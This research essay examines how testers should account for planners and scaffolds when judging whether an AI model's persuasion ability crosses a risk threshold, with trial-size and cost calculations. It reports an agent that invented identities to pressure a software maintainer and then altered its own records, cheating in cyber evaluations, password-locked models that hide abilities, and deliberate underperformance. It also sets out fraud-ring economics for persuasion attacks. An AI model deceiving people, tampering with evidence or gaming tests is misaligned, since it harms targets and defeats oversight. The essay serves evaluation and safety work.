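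In July 2026 an AI agent attempted a long deception of a real person, outside any game. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given several models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get a harmful change accepted into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several online identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer spotted the harmful code and refused to approve it.

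Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, so the case shows that a current model can start a deception on its own, sustain it over many steps and adapt it when someone objects. A ten-turn persuasion test would not detect this, because its participants talk to one chatbot with one identity. The fake accounts also had to seem independent of one another, which made the story harder to maintain.

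It is much weaker evidence about how often agents do this or how well. AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, mostly from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI had switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

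The case provides no evidence about added search either way. AISI doesn't describe a procedure that compared messages before sending them, or a second set of runs with such a procedure. The maintainer could inspect the code itself, and no wording would have made it harmless, so the case doesn't show that a planner would have helped by foreseeing the public challenge and preparing a better story. The agent's performance without a planner also doesn't show that it wouldn't benefit from one, because the deception didn't work.

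The table combines the argument from task structure with the evidence so far. "Planning" here means lookahead or an opponent model, not best-of-N selection alone.

| Task | Expected benefit from planning | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One short chat about a policy | Low | Weak: the large trials tested selection, not lookahead |
| One charity appeal | Low to moderate, mainly from timing the request | Weak: GDP-Zero's trial with people was small and found no clear rise in donations |
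| Persuading someone who reveals little | High | Moderate in guessing games between models; weak with people, who volunteer a lot |
| A single negotiation | Moderate | Weak: rollouts helped with people in 2017, but by much less than with a simulated opponent |
| Repeated bargaining with one opponent | High | Moderate between language models (Liu and colleagues); none with people |
| Talks among several parties | High if all parties plan, uncertain for one | Moderate in simulation (Konishi and colleagues); weak with people, since Cicero's success came mostly from its moves |
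| Catching liars in a group | High | Moderate: one small trial with people (Rahimirad and colleagues) and larger tests between models |
| Keeping up a deception with several identities | Probably high, though good records may be enough | Very weak: one failed attempt, with no comparison (AISI) |

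## How much can others, or the model itself, add after testing?

A developer tests a model before release, but other people can keep building software around it for as long as it is available. Davidson (2023) calls such additions "post-training enhancements", techniques that improve a model's performance after its initial development. They include web browsing, prompts to think step by step and further training on specific data. Most measurements of how much they add come from coding and research tasks, where a program can check the answer.

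### One model, several scaffolds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on the same questions. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, which have to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model repeatedly thinks, uses a tool and reads the result. The second uses the same model as planner, actor and rater, and the rater can send an answer back for more work. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out.

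The table shows the share of correct answers on the harder of two levels. It leaves out attempts affected by a software fault at one provider.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Full plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

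Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The three Claude models followed that pattern on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus had the largest gap, 28 points.

That gap may overstate the effect of the scaffold's structure, because ReAct ran with a different set of tools. The other two scaffolds used the same tools, and Opus's scores with them differ by only about one point. Between these two scaffolds, writing a full plan first raised Gemini's score by 11 points and lowered Haiku's by 26. On the easier questions, Haiku scored 23% when it planned first, about half its score with the simple loop.

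The collapse in Haiku's score shows that a tester can't assume that a model's score with a scaffold is an upper limit. Rollouts might not hurt Haiku, though, because a dialogue planner plans again after every reply. Starace also left reasoning mode off for every model, so some of the gains might disappear in models that reason before responding.

Starace cites a gap of similar size in coding, where Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% with little elicitation and 62% with a lot.

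Heavily engineered software doesn't always beat a simple loop, though. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's own scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their models, measuring how long a task a model can complete in each. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's simple ReAct loop. GPT-5 did, if anything, worse in Codex than in METR's Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best. Triframe closely resembles best-of-N selection, so METR already uses a simple form of search when it tests agents. In preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so the best scaffold seems to depend on the model.

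An older experiment came even closer to best-of-N selection. METR (2024) tested GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks. OpenAI's further training had raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then added better tools and used a reward model to choose among eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Two ready-made scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

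Scaffolds have sometimes added much more. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised average success on a coding benchmark by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal scaffold. New models in a minimal scaffold didn't match the previous generation's best agent. The gap has since shown signs of closing. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds have become less useful, the benchmark has become too easy, or scaffold builders haven't yet caught up with the newest models.

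It's also hard to tell how much each part of a scaffold contributes. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues estimated scaffold effects from leaderboard results for 18 models, but their data were too coarse to separate the effects of individual components.

### A scaffold can change behaviour too

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured the safety of models' answers, not the models' ability. Six models answered questions that test for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and appropriate refusal, both directly and in three scaffolds. Across 60,112 scored answers, ReAct and a scaffold with a critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. The third scaffold, "map-reduce", splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the share by 7.3 points.

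Much of that drop may come from the test format, because most of the questions were multiple-choice and the copies that answered the parts usually didn't see the options. The average also combines opposite effects. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

A persuasion scaffold that splits the work among copies of the model could have a similar problem. A copy that sees only the instruction to write two sentences about overheads can't respond to the donor's worry. It also can't see whether the whole conversation is manipulative, so it has less reason to refuse. Gringras didn't test persuasion, so this is a guess, but the possibility is a good reason for testers to count refusals separately for each scaffold.

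### How testers estimate what they have missed

Nobody can try every scaffold that someone might build later. METR (2024) wrote guidelines for estimating what moderate further effort would achieve without doing all of it. Testers first improve the model's prompts, tools and training on one set of tasks. They then run the finished agent on a separate set, to avoid rewarding a scaffold that works only on the tasks its builders practised on. Finally, they read the transcripts of failed runs and sort the failures into three groups:

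- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusals, software bugs and submitting an answer without checking it. Testers fix the problem and run the task again, or count the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons incorrectly about a difficult concept. Testers try to reduce them on the first set of tasks but leave them in the final score.
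- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Testers can treat these as spurious, or work on them beforehand and leave the rest in the score.

Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 test tasks, refuses 15 and fails 45 for reasons that are hard to fix. If the testers count the refusals as successes, its score is 55. If they instead stop the agent from refusing and rerun those 15 tasks, its score will probably be below 55, because it may fail some of them for other reasons.

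The testers finish by stating that they don't think another team could easily do much better. METR suggests checking this by having another team try. Its wider protocol, offered as an early example, then adjusts the score for extra effort people might put in later and compares the result with the threshold. METR calls its elicitation guidelines informed guesses, and at the time it hadn't confirmed by experiment that failures fall into the groups they describe.

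An outside evaluator may also have to rely on information from the developer. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it drew on its own results, the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's statements about elicitation.

The AI Security Institute uses a checklist with many of the same elements, including a baseline, a pilot study, precautions against leaking test tasks and a search for egregious failures. Its researchers also record techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

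Even so, UK AISI doesn't always try to get a model's best performance. To measure how long a cyber task models can complete, it uses a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text). It acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate the measure. In a separate cyber exercise, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and judged that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. But a larger budget doesn't always help. When METR quadrupled Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code to 32 million tokens, its preliminary result barely changed.

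### When prompting isn't enough

Some abilities may stay hidden until someone trains the model further. For *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They made some of these models harder to unlock with a technique called circuit-breaking, then tried to recover the abilities without the password.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only further training recovered the ability in the models that were harder to unlock. The results also suggest that combining techniques helps, and the researchers recommend further training wherever testers can do it.

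A charity appeal is free-form writing, so it is more like the code task than a multiple-choice question. A persuasion test that relies on prompts might therefore miss an ability that further training would reveal. This is only an analogy, since the researchers hid the abilities on purpose and didn't study persuasion. It also suggests a limit on search, because a planner can choose only from the drafts a model writes and can't find the most persuasive kind if the model never writes it.

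### Do these gaps carry over to persuasion?

A 28-point gap on GAIA can't be converted into an effect on people, because every GAIA question has a correct answer that a better agent could find, while some people won't donate no matter what message they receive.

The gap in persuasion is arguably large, because developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can score, and persuading a person isn't one of them. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* thinks this training has brought out much of the easily accessible ability on such tasks, but that models may still underperform on messier work with goals that are hard to check. As a rough upper bound, the contributor suggests assuming that better elicitation could make a model as good at messy tasks as it is at the ones in its training. Applying this bound to persuasion would require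 a way to compare skill at persuasion with skill at tasks such as fixing bugs, and there is no obvious scale for that.

It's also uncertain how much easy checking matters. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes the view that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. But its author analyzed METR's tasks and concluded that simple, measurable properties don't describe the models' strengths very well.

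Slow feedback also makes it harder for an attacker to improve a persuasion scaffold, because they have to wait for people to respond, whereas a coding scaffold can be tested automatically overnight. A team would need about 2,000 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the donation difference in Google's policy studies (12% versus 15%). Comparing ten versions would take about 20,000 people, roughly twice as many as took part in all nine of Google's studies.

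It is also harder to tell which failures testers could fix. Testers can recognise and fix a refusal or a chatbot that keeps repeating itself. But if a donor politely says no, the transcript doesn't show whether a better reply would have changed her mind. Testers can still keep development and testing separate by choosing the prompt and planner with one group of people and topics and running the final trial with another.

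The gains measured directly in persuasion are modest. In the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing among drafts helped companies' models much less than it helped open models with little conversational training. METR likewise improved GPT-4 only a little after OpenAI's own training. I think a scaffold usually adds less once a developer has trained a model well for the task, but Opus's results on GAIA suggest this doesn't always hold.

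### What different attackers have

The AI Security Institute considers skill, expertise and computing power. For persuasion, records of real conversations and the ability to retrain the model also matter.

| Resource | What it lets an attacker add | How an attacker could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Access through a company's service | Prompts, several drafts, simulated targets | Open an account, which the company can monitor or close |
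| Open weights | Further training, fewer refusals, use that no company can monitor | Download a model that may be less capable than the best |
| Computing power | More drafts and longer rollouts | Rent it |
| Engineering skill | A scaffold that improves results | Learn it, hire someone or use a coding agent |
| Records of real conversations | A reward model that predicts real reactions | Talk to many people, or obtain someone else's records |

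An attacker doesn't need a model's weights to run a planner. The planner GDP-Zero, for example, used ChatGPT through ordinary prompts. With the weights, an attacker can also retrain the model, and METR expects that a small amount of retraining would remove most ethical refusals. But the best open models are somewhat behind the best closed ones. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the lag is similar in persuasion, a test of today's best closed model gives some idea of how persuasive the models that anyone can retrain may be within a year.

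Using more computation on each message helps most when an attacker has few targets. Picking the best of 12 drafts takes 24 calls to a model instead of one. Suppose a fraud ring can make 2.4 million calls and sends each person one individually written appeal. Without selection, it can contact 2.4 million people, and if 2% pay, it receives 48,000 payments. With selection, it can contact only 100,000 people, so even if 3% pay, it receives 3,000. But if the ring has only 100,000 addresses, selection raises the number of payments from 2,000 to 3,000. A ring with many addresses would do better to search once for a good message and send it to everyone.

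Published papers reduce the skill needed to build a planner, but not to notice that it isn't working. The ready-made scaffolds in METR's 2024 experiment lowered performance, and GDP-Zero's advantage almost disappeared at one of its settings. A coder would find such a problem within hours by running tests, but a fraudster with a slightly worse planner would only see a few more people stop replying, which could easily be chance.

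Records of real conversations may be the scarcest resource. Someone can rent computers and download a model in a day, but records accumulate only as people respond. The records matter because they can raise ρ, the correlation between predicted and true effects, and the gain from selection is proportional to ρ.

Suppose the ring sorts its appeals into 50 kinds. Their true effects have a standard deviation σ of 1.5 pp, and individual reactions to the same kind vary with a standard deviation s of 20 pp. If the ring averages the results of n conversations for each kind, then

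ρ = σ / √(σ² + s²/n)

With 18 conversations of each kind (900 in total), ρ is about 0.3. The ring needs 100 of each kind (5,000 in total) to reach 0.6. These numbers are invented. A good reward model can learn from fewer conversations than this simple average requires, because it applies what it learns from one message to similar ones.

The records must also include outcomes, which political campaigners can rarely observe. Paid raters' judgments can't easily replace that data. METR trained its reward model for agents on 8,947 human ratings of individual actions. Raters can often tell whether an action makes sense, but it is much harder for them to judge how a message will affect a stranger.

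A test team may therefore be better equipped than many attackers. Few attackers could collect as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model, although an established sales or fraud operation might have more.

### What the model could build for itself

An agent that can run code and call other copies of a model has the parts for a simple planner. It could save five drafts to a file, have one copy play the donor and another compare the results, and then send the best draft. It could also keep notes on what the donor has said, or write a short program like the one that would beat the MindGames bot. Some ordinary products already have some of these parts. METR notes that the main agent in Claude Code can start subagents on its own to search code or plan its next steps.

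A planner that the agent built would have the same weaknesses as anyone else's, including a simulated donor who agrees too easily. The agent would also lack records of real conversations unless someone gave it access to them. A fundraising agent that talks to donors every day might have thousands of these records, along with the amounts the donors gave.

The evidence on whether agents can improve their own scaffolds is indirect. METR's example protocol lists changing an agent's scaffold to improve performance among the tasks that take a person 4 to 16 hours. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes a more ambitious test, in which agents train small language models without human help or starter code and choose the data and methods themselves. The score is an average across four models and seven benchmarks. A high score would show that an agent can improve another model when a benchmark supplies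 the feedback. To build a better persuader, the agent would need to get that feedback from people.

METR's transcripts also contain some discouraging examples. In several runs of a task that limited how often the agent could query a function, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results, so it got no information from them. In another run, it made a four-step plan, recognised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. An agent with these habits would waste its few chances with a real donor. These are anecdotes about a model that Anthropic has since replaced, and newer models may do better.

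An agent might also build a planner without instructions. This is worth testing because the agent that invented false identities in July 2026 used its tools to pressure a real person without anyone telling it to.

A test in which the model can only write the next message can't detect any of this. The model may be able to build a planner and inclined to use one, but it has no tools to build it with, so it can rehearse only in its own reasoning. A tight token limit has a similar effect, because an agent with barely enough tokens to write its replies doesn't have enough to rehearse them first.

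Testers could compare three versions of the same agent by having each exchange emails with volunteers. The first would have only a chat window. The second would also have code execution, access to copies of itself and time between messages, but no suggestion about how to use them. The third would have the same tools and an instruction to rehearse. If the second persuaded more people than the first, the testers could read its logs to see whether it had built a planner or used the tools in some other way. If the third did better still, that would show the agent could gain from rehearsal but hadn't rehearsed enough without the instruction.

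Tools also give an agent new ways to cheat. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a persuasion test, an agent that could run code might alter the record of a volunteer's answer instead of changing her mind. Testers would have to keep the survey on a system the agent can't reach and check the logs before counting a changed answer as persuasion.

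## How should a threshold decision treat a system that was not tested?

A test result covers only the systems the testers built, however well they guard against cheating. Suppose a developer has measured how far its model shifts opinions with a good prompt and no search, and the result is below the threshold. Nobody has tested the model with a planner, and the developer has to decide before release what to do about that.

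### Five ways to handle an untested planner

| Option | Main cost | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Test the search-augmented system with people | Hundreds or thousands of participants, plus the work of building a good planner | A claim about that planner, on that task, with people like the participants |
| Screen many versions on simulated targets, then test the promising ones with people | Computing, a smaller trial and the risk of discarding a version that works | A choice of what to test |
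| Add a safety margin to the plain model's result | Safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary | A decision, if there is evidence for the size of the margin |
| Claim only what the test covered | Almost nothing | A statement about the plain model, but no conclusion about what others could build |
| Treat the threshold as reached | Safeguards, restricted access or a delay, perhaps for a harmless model | Release under safeguards without knowing how persuasive the model can be |

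A trial with people gives stronger evidence when the score is high than when it is low. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a demonstrated ability sets a lower bound on what the model can do. A low score might only mean that the team built a bad planner.

Screening planners in simulation reduces the number of participants needed but can reject a planner that works. Suppose a team has 20 versions, of which two work, and its simulation passes 70% of good versions and 30% of bad ones. On average, it passes about seven. Testing seven versions and the plain model with 1,170 people each takes about 9,400 people, while testing all 20 versions and the plain model takes about 24,600. There is a 9% chance that the simulation rejects both good versions. If the simulator is no better than chance, as the models were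 when Pohl and colleagues asked them to rank comments, the seven versions it picks would include neither good one 41% of the time. The best result with people is probably partly due to luck, so the team should test that version again with new participants before reporting its effect.

It is hard to choose the size of a safety margin because a new scaffold can improve a model's results by more than most people would have allowed for. Barnett and Thiergart describe a hacking test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

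Gains in persuasion have been much smaller, but it's unclear how to turn them into a margin. Selection raised Llama-3.1-8B's effect from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, a gain of about three points, or 50%. For a model that already shifts people by 12 pp, adding three points gives 15 pp, while adding 50% gives 18 pp. A margin based on commercial models, which gained 0.63 pp on average, would be smaller still. A developer should therefore explain which kind of model its margin comes from and why it expects the gain to carry over.

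Claiming only what the test covered is honest, and it may be enough if nobody can change the set-up. For example, a museum that runs a chatbot with a fixed prompt on its own website doesn't need to know what the model could do with a planner added. A company that sells access to the model does need to know, because customers can write their own software around it.

A developer that took the most cautious option and treated every untested scaffold as dangerous would have to treat every model as over the threshold, because there will always be some scaffold that nobody has tried. The threshold would then no longer distinguish between models.

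### When is another test worth running?

Further testing is needed when the plausible gain from search could change the decision. A developer needs three numbers to apply this rule: the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the plain model's effect (U), the largest gain that search could plausibly add (G), and the threshold (T).

- If U + G is below T, the developer can decide without testing a planner, as long as it publishes G and the reasons for it.
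- If U is below T but U + G is not, the developer should test a planner. If the safeguards would cost less than the trial, it can simply treat the threshold as reached.
- If T falls inside the plain model's confidence interval, the developer needs a larger trial of the plain model or a direct test of the system with search.
- If even the lower end of the interval is above T, the model has reached the threshold and testing a planner can't change that.

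Suppose, using invented figures, that U is 12 pp and G is 3 pp, so the model might reach 15 pp with search. The developer needs to test the search-augmented system if the threshold is 14 pp, but not if it is 20 pp, because even the full gain would leave the model 5 pp short.

The developer can often avoid estimating G precisely by first calculating the gap between U and T. If T is 20 pp, search would have to add 8 pp to reach it, about three and a half times the average gain for the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. If T is 14 pp, search would have to add only 2 pp, less than that average gain.

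Adding U and G is deliberately cautious. Suppose the plain model's effect is 10 ± 2 pp and a separate trial of a planner measured a gain of 1 ± 2 pp. The upper limits add up to 15 pp, but independent errors rarely both reach their limits. The combined effect is 11 pp, with a margin of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 pp. Its upper limit is therefore 13.8 pp, just below a threshold of 14 pp. This calculation makes sense only if the gain comes from a trial of the planner in question. If G is a judgement about planners that nobody has tested, the developer should use the simple sum.

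Trials with people are the best source for G. Gains measured against simulated targets should be adjusted downward, since the 2017 negotiator gained only about a quarter as much with people. For some tasks, such as a fraud that lasts for weeks, no trial gives even a rough figure. A developer that can't defend any value of G can't use the rule to skip the test.

### Why a percentage-point effect is not a measure of harm

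Google's threshold concerns severe harm and, like other real thresholds, is not a number of percentage points. A persuasion trial measures how far people move on a scale just after a conversation. Several other things have to happen before that movement leads to large-scale harm.

For a chatbot to persuade people, they must first be willing to talk to it. Participants in the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average. It is unclear how many people would hold a long political conversation with a chatbot outside a paid survey, and the researchers call this a critical bottleneck. The change in people's views must also last. When the researchers contacted participants again after a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

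Suppose 1% of the people a campaign reaches have a full conversation, the immediate effect is 12 percentage points (pp), and 40% of that effect lasts. The average lasting shift across everyone reached is then 0.01 × 12 × 0.4 = 0.048 pp. A planner that raised the immediate effect to 15 pp would increase this average to 0.060 pp. Getting 2% of people to talk, without a planner, would increase it to 0.096 pp. For this campaign, finding a better way to start conversations would matter more than adding a planner.

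Fraud is different because a few victims can account for all the harm. If a better planner raised the share of people who paid a fake charity from 2% to 3%, the average opinion of the charity might hardly change, but the fraudsters would take 50% more money. A test for this threat should measure payments, and its threshold should depend on how many people the fraudsters can contact and how much each victim loses.

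The 14 pp and 20 pp in the example are therefore placeholders. A developer that uses such a number has to explain why an effect of that size in a short trial would correspond to severe harm outside the trial. It should also choose the number before seeing the result, because a team that has measured 13.5 pp has an incentive to set the threshold at 14 pp.

### The price of precision

The size of a trial depends on how small a difference it has to detect. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of individual results. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

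n ≈ 15.7 · σ² / δ²

Halving δ quadruples the number of participants needed. Assuming σ is 20 points, a trial needs about 1,170 people per group to detect the average gain of 2.32 pp from selection in open models, and about 15,800 per group to detect the 0.63 pp gain in companies' models. At £4 per participant, the trials would cost about £9,400 and £126,000, respectively.

An assumed σ of 20 is probably somewhat high for a well-designed trial. In the third experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, σ was at most about 17. The gain of 0.80 pp had a p-value below 0.001, so the standard error was at most about 0.24 pp. The ceiling of 17 assumes that all 19,812 participants were in this comparison, half with selection and half without. If fewer were, the ceiling would be lower.

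The researchers got the figure that low partly by asking people their opinions before the conversation and adjusting for them. If opinions have a standard deviation of 28 points and the answers before and after the conversation correlate at 0.8, the adjustment reduces the standard deviation to 28 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 16.8. The trial then needs 64% fewer people.

Testing whether a model with search is below a threshold can take far fewer people than measuring how much search adds. The developer can compare the model with search directly to a control group. Suppose the plain model's true effect is 10 pp and search adds 0.63 pp, for a total of 10.63 pp. Showing that this is below a 14 pp threshold means resolving a difference of 3.37 pp, which takes about 550 people per group.

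| Question | Difference to resolve | People per group if σ is 20 | People per group if σ is 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does search add anything, if the true gain is 2.32 pp? | 2.32 pp | 1,170 | 840 |
| Does search add anything, if the true gain is 0.63 pp? | 0.63 pp | 15,800 | 11,400 |
| Is the system below 14 pp, if its true effect is 10.63 pp? | 3.37 pp | 550 | 400 |
| Is the system below 14 pp, if its true effect is 13 pp? | 1 pp | 6,280 | 4,540 |

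The last row shows that the trial becomes expensive when the system is close to the threshold. At some point, applying the safeguards may cost less than recruiting another few thousand participants. The figures also cover only one task and one population. Repeating the 550-person comparison for three subjects in three countries, as in Google's studies, would take about 9,900 people.

### What can a failed attempt to find an ability prove?

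A developer that tests ten planners and finds nothing worrying has shown that those ten aren't dangerous. It can't draw conclusions about an eleventh without assuming something about how that planner compares with the others.

Suppose the planners that outsiders build are as good on average as the ones the developer tried. If the developer tests k planners and outsiders build m, each planner is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that an outsider built the best one is m / (m + k). With 10 planners on each side, this is 50%. With 10 tested planners and 90 built by outsiders, it is 90%. Testing a finite list of scaffolds therefore can't prove an upper limit, even if nobody invents a better method. The calculation doesn't show how much better the outsider's planner would be, and it might be only slightly better.

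New models can also raise the limit. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) notes that a model might use models released after it as tools. A planner built around today's model could use next year's model as its simulated donor. If next year's model predicted people better, today's model would become more persuasive without being changed.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to bring out an ability isn't, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That seems right for a weak attempt but too pessimistic when a skilled team has looked hard. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone could build a planner that takes its model over the threshold. If a team that would find such a planner 70% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.80), or about 7%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 17%.

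For misuse, the team has a definite standard, because it only has to do better than the attackers. *Declare and Justify* suggests giving testers advantages over attackers, such as models without safety training and permission to train them further. Attackers gain the same advantages if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, so a developer that relies on its testers' better access also has to show that its weights are secure.

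There's no such standard for what the model might do on its own. It could use an ability that no tester thought of, or deliberately underperform in the test. For this kind of risk, *Declare and Justify* finds no clear way at present to justify assuming that testers have fully brought out a model's abilities. A persuasion test can therefore support a claim about fraudsters with a stated budget much better than a claim about everything an AI agent might do with the same tools.

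The paper asks developers to publish the assumptions behind a safety claim, justify them and let outside experts review them. Three of these assumptions apply directly to an untested planner:

- The developer has considered all the relevant threats. A company that thought only about political chats would miss a fraudster who exchanges emails with one victim for a month.
- A model that fails the test would also fail at the dangerous task. This is doubtful for a ten-minute conversation, because a model could be unable to change someone's opinion of a tax policy in that time and still win a lonely person's trust over several weeks.
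- The testers brought out enough of the model's ability. For misuse, "enough" means at least as much as the attackers could.

The paper proposes that regulation could stop further development and some releases if a developer can't justify its assumptions. Halting over every unproven assumption would be hard to defend for persuasion, where the measured gains from search are mostly small, but easier to defend for a model whose plain score is already close to a well-argued threshold. In other cases, a published safety margin or extra monitoring would be more proportionate.

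### Hazards, consent and endless variants

A team that tests a search-augmented persuader has to build one first, and someone could steal or copy it. The added danger depends on which part they get. A basic planner adds little, because researchers have already published several. Hackenburg and colleagues also published the code and replication materials for their trial. A reward model trained on thousands of real conversations is more useful to an attacker, since few attackers have the records to make one.

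The team can keep the reward model and the conversations on a restricted server, give the people who run the trial access only to the finished chatbot, and delete what it no longer needs. It can publish the size of the effect without the prompts or the trained model. It can also train the reward model on charity appeals or consumer choices instead of real fraud, although the result would then be weaker evidence about fraud.

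Ethics limits what the team can do to participants. Hackenburg and colleagues told people in a consent form that they might talk to an AI model, and debriefed them after the trial. Ethics bodies at Oxford and MIT and a board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the research. No such body should approve a trial that secretly defrauds people or deceives them for weeks.

Even political conversations can leave participants misinformed. In the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one across the trial. The debrief should therefore correct the particular inaccurate claims each participant heard, because a general statement that the chatbot was trying to persuade people isn't enough.

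Researchers can use harmless tasks, such as the bonus donations and invented funds in earlier trials, or a deception game in which everyone has agreed that some players may lie. These tasks show whether planning helps a model choose its timing and questions and keep its story straight. They don't show how someone would react to a threat or a false romance, so the developer still has to argue that the gain from search would be similar there. If it can't make that case, it should use a larger safety margin for threats and false romances.

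The last objection is that "test everything" is impractical advice, because a planner has too many possible settings. Four draft counts, three lookahead depths, five simulated targets and three reward models already make 180 combinations. Testing each combination on 550 people, with a shared control group of 550, would require almost 100,000 participants.

A fixed budget for elicitation limits how much work the developer has to do. The developer names the attackers it is worried about, estimates their resources, and gives its own team at least as much. For a fraud ring that sends charity appeals by email, the budget might be two engineers for six weeks, records of 5,000 conversations, and an hour of computing per message. The team uses the budget however it likes to find the best system, then tests that system on new people. If the team stops early because the first planner looks weak, it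 hasn't matched the effort the attacker could make.

This arrangement gives a developer an incentive to name only weak attackers. An outside reviewer should therefore see the list and the budget before testing starts, and be able to ask why the ring has 5,000 records rather than 50,000. Experience with real fraud would help the reviewer more than experience with language models.

The decision rule can also determine when to test again. If the upper limit, U, is 12 pp and the threshold is 20 pp, the developer should retest when new evidence makes a gain of 8 pp plausible. If the threshold is 14 pp and adding a planner has brought U to 13 pp, the developer should retest when a gain of just 1 pp becomes plausible. Retesting on a fixed schedule, such as every six months while the model is on sale, would catch improvements that nobody at the company had noticed.

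Retesting works only if the developer can act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add monitoring or withdraw access. A developer that releases a model's weights can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so the safety margin for an open model has to cover the improvements the developer expects over the years people will use it.

### What a report should disclose

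Readers can check a threshold decision only if they know what the testers tried. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, developed with advice from 23 experts. It rates how clearly a company reports a test, so a badly designed test can still get a good rating. They wrote the standard for benchmarks rather than trials with people, but say that many of its points apply to other dangers.

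Under the standard, a report should describe how the model was elicited, including the prompts, the tools, any scaffold and any best-of-N selection. To get full marks, it must also state the limits on computing time and describe these methods in detail. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that scores 47.3% in a standard set-up, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% with more scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five answers. A reader who saw only the first figure would not know that the model could score higher.

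The standard also calls for results from substantially different conditions, or a statement that the developer didn't test any. Under the standard, changing only how a model samples its answers usually doesn't count. Comparing results with and without best-of-N selection would probably not be enough by itself, but comparing results with and without a planner and a simulated target might be.

Its recommendation to use the maximum score doesn't suit persuasion. For biology questions, a model's best single score can matter a great deal, because one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. In a persuasion trial, the participant whose opinion changed most might have changed it anyway, so the highest individual score is mostly noise. The useful maximum is the average effect of the most persuasive system, measured again with new participants.

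Some details of a persuasion planner would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to leave out hazardous details if they share them with an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. For a planner, these details could include the prompts, the reward model and the tactics that worked best. The public report can still give the effect, the budget and the type of search.

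The checklist below adapts these ideas to persuasion and adds the items needed to decide how to treat an untested planner. Its entries describe an imaginary test.

| What to disclose | Imaginary entry |
|---|---|
| Threat and attackers | A fraud ring that sends fake charity appeals by email through a paid account, with 5,000 past conversations |
| Task, and why it stands in for the threat | An appeal for a real charity by email; it tests trust and timing but not threats |
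| Model version and active safeguards | The release version, plus a version trained not to refuse; no refusals in the trial |
| Type of search | Twelve drafts from four strategies, with two simulated replies for each |
| Limits on effort | Two engineers for six weeks; one hour and 2,000 model calls per message |
| Versions tried and dropped | Nine, with the reason for dropping each one |
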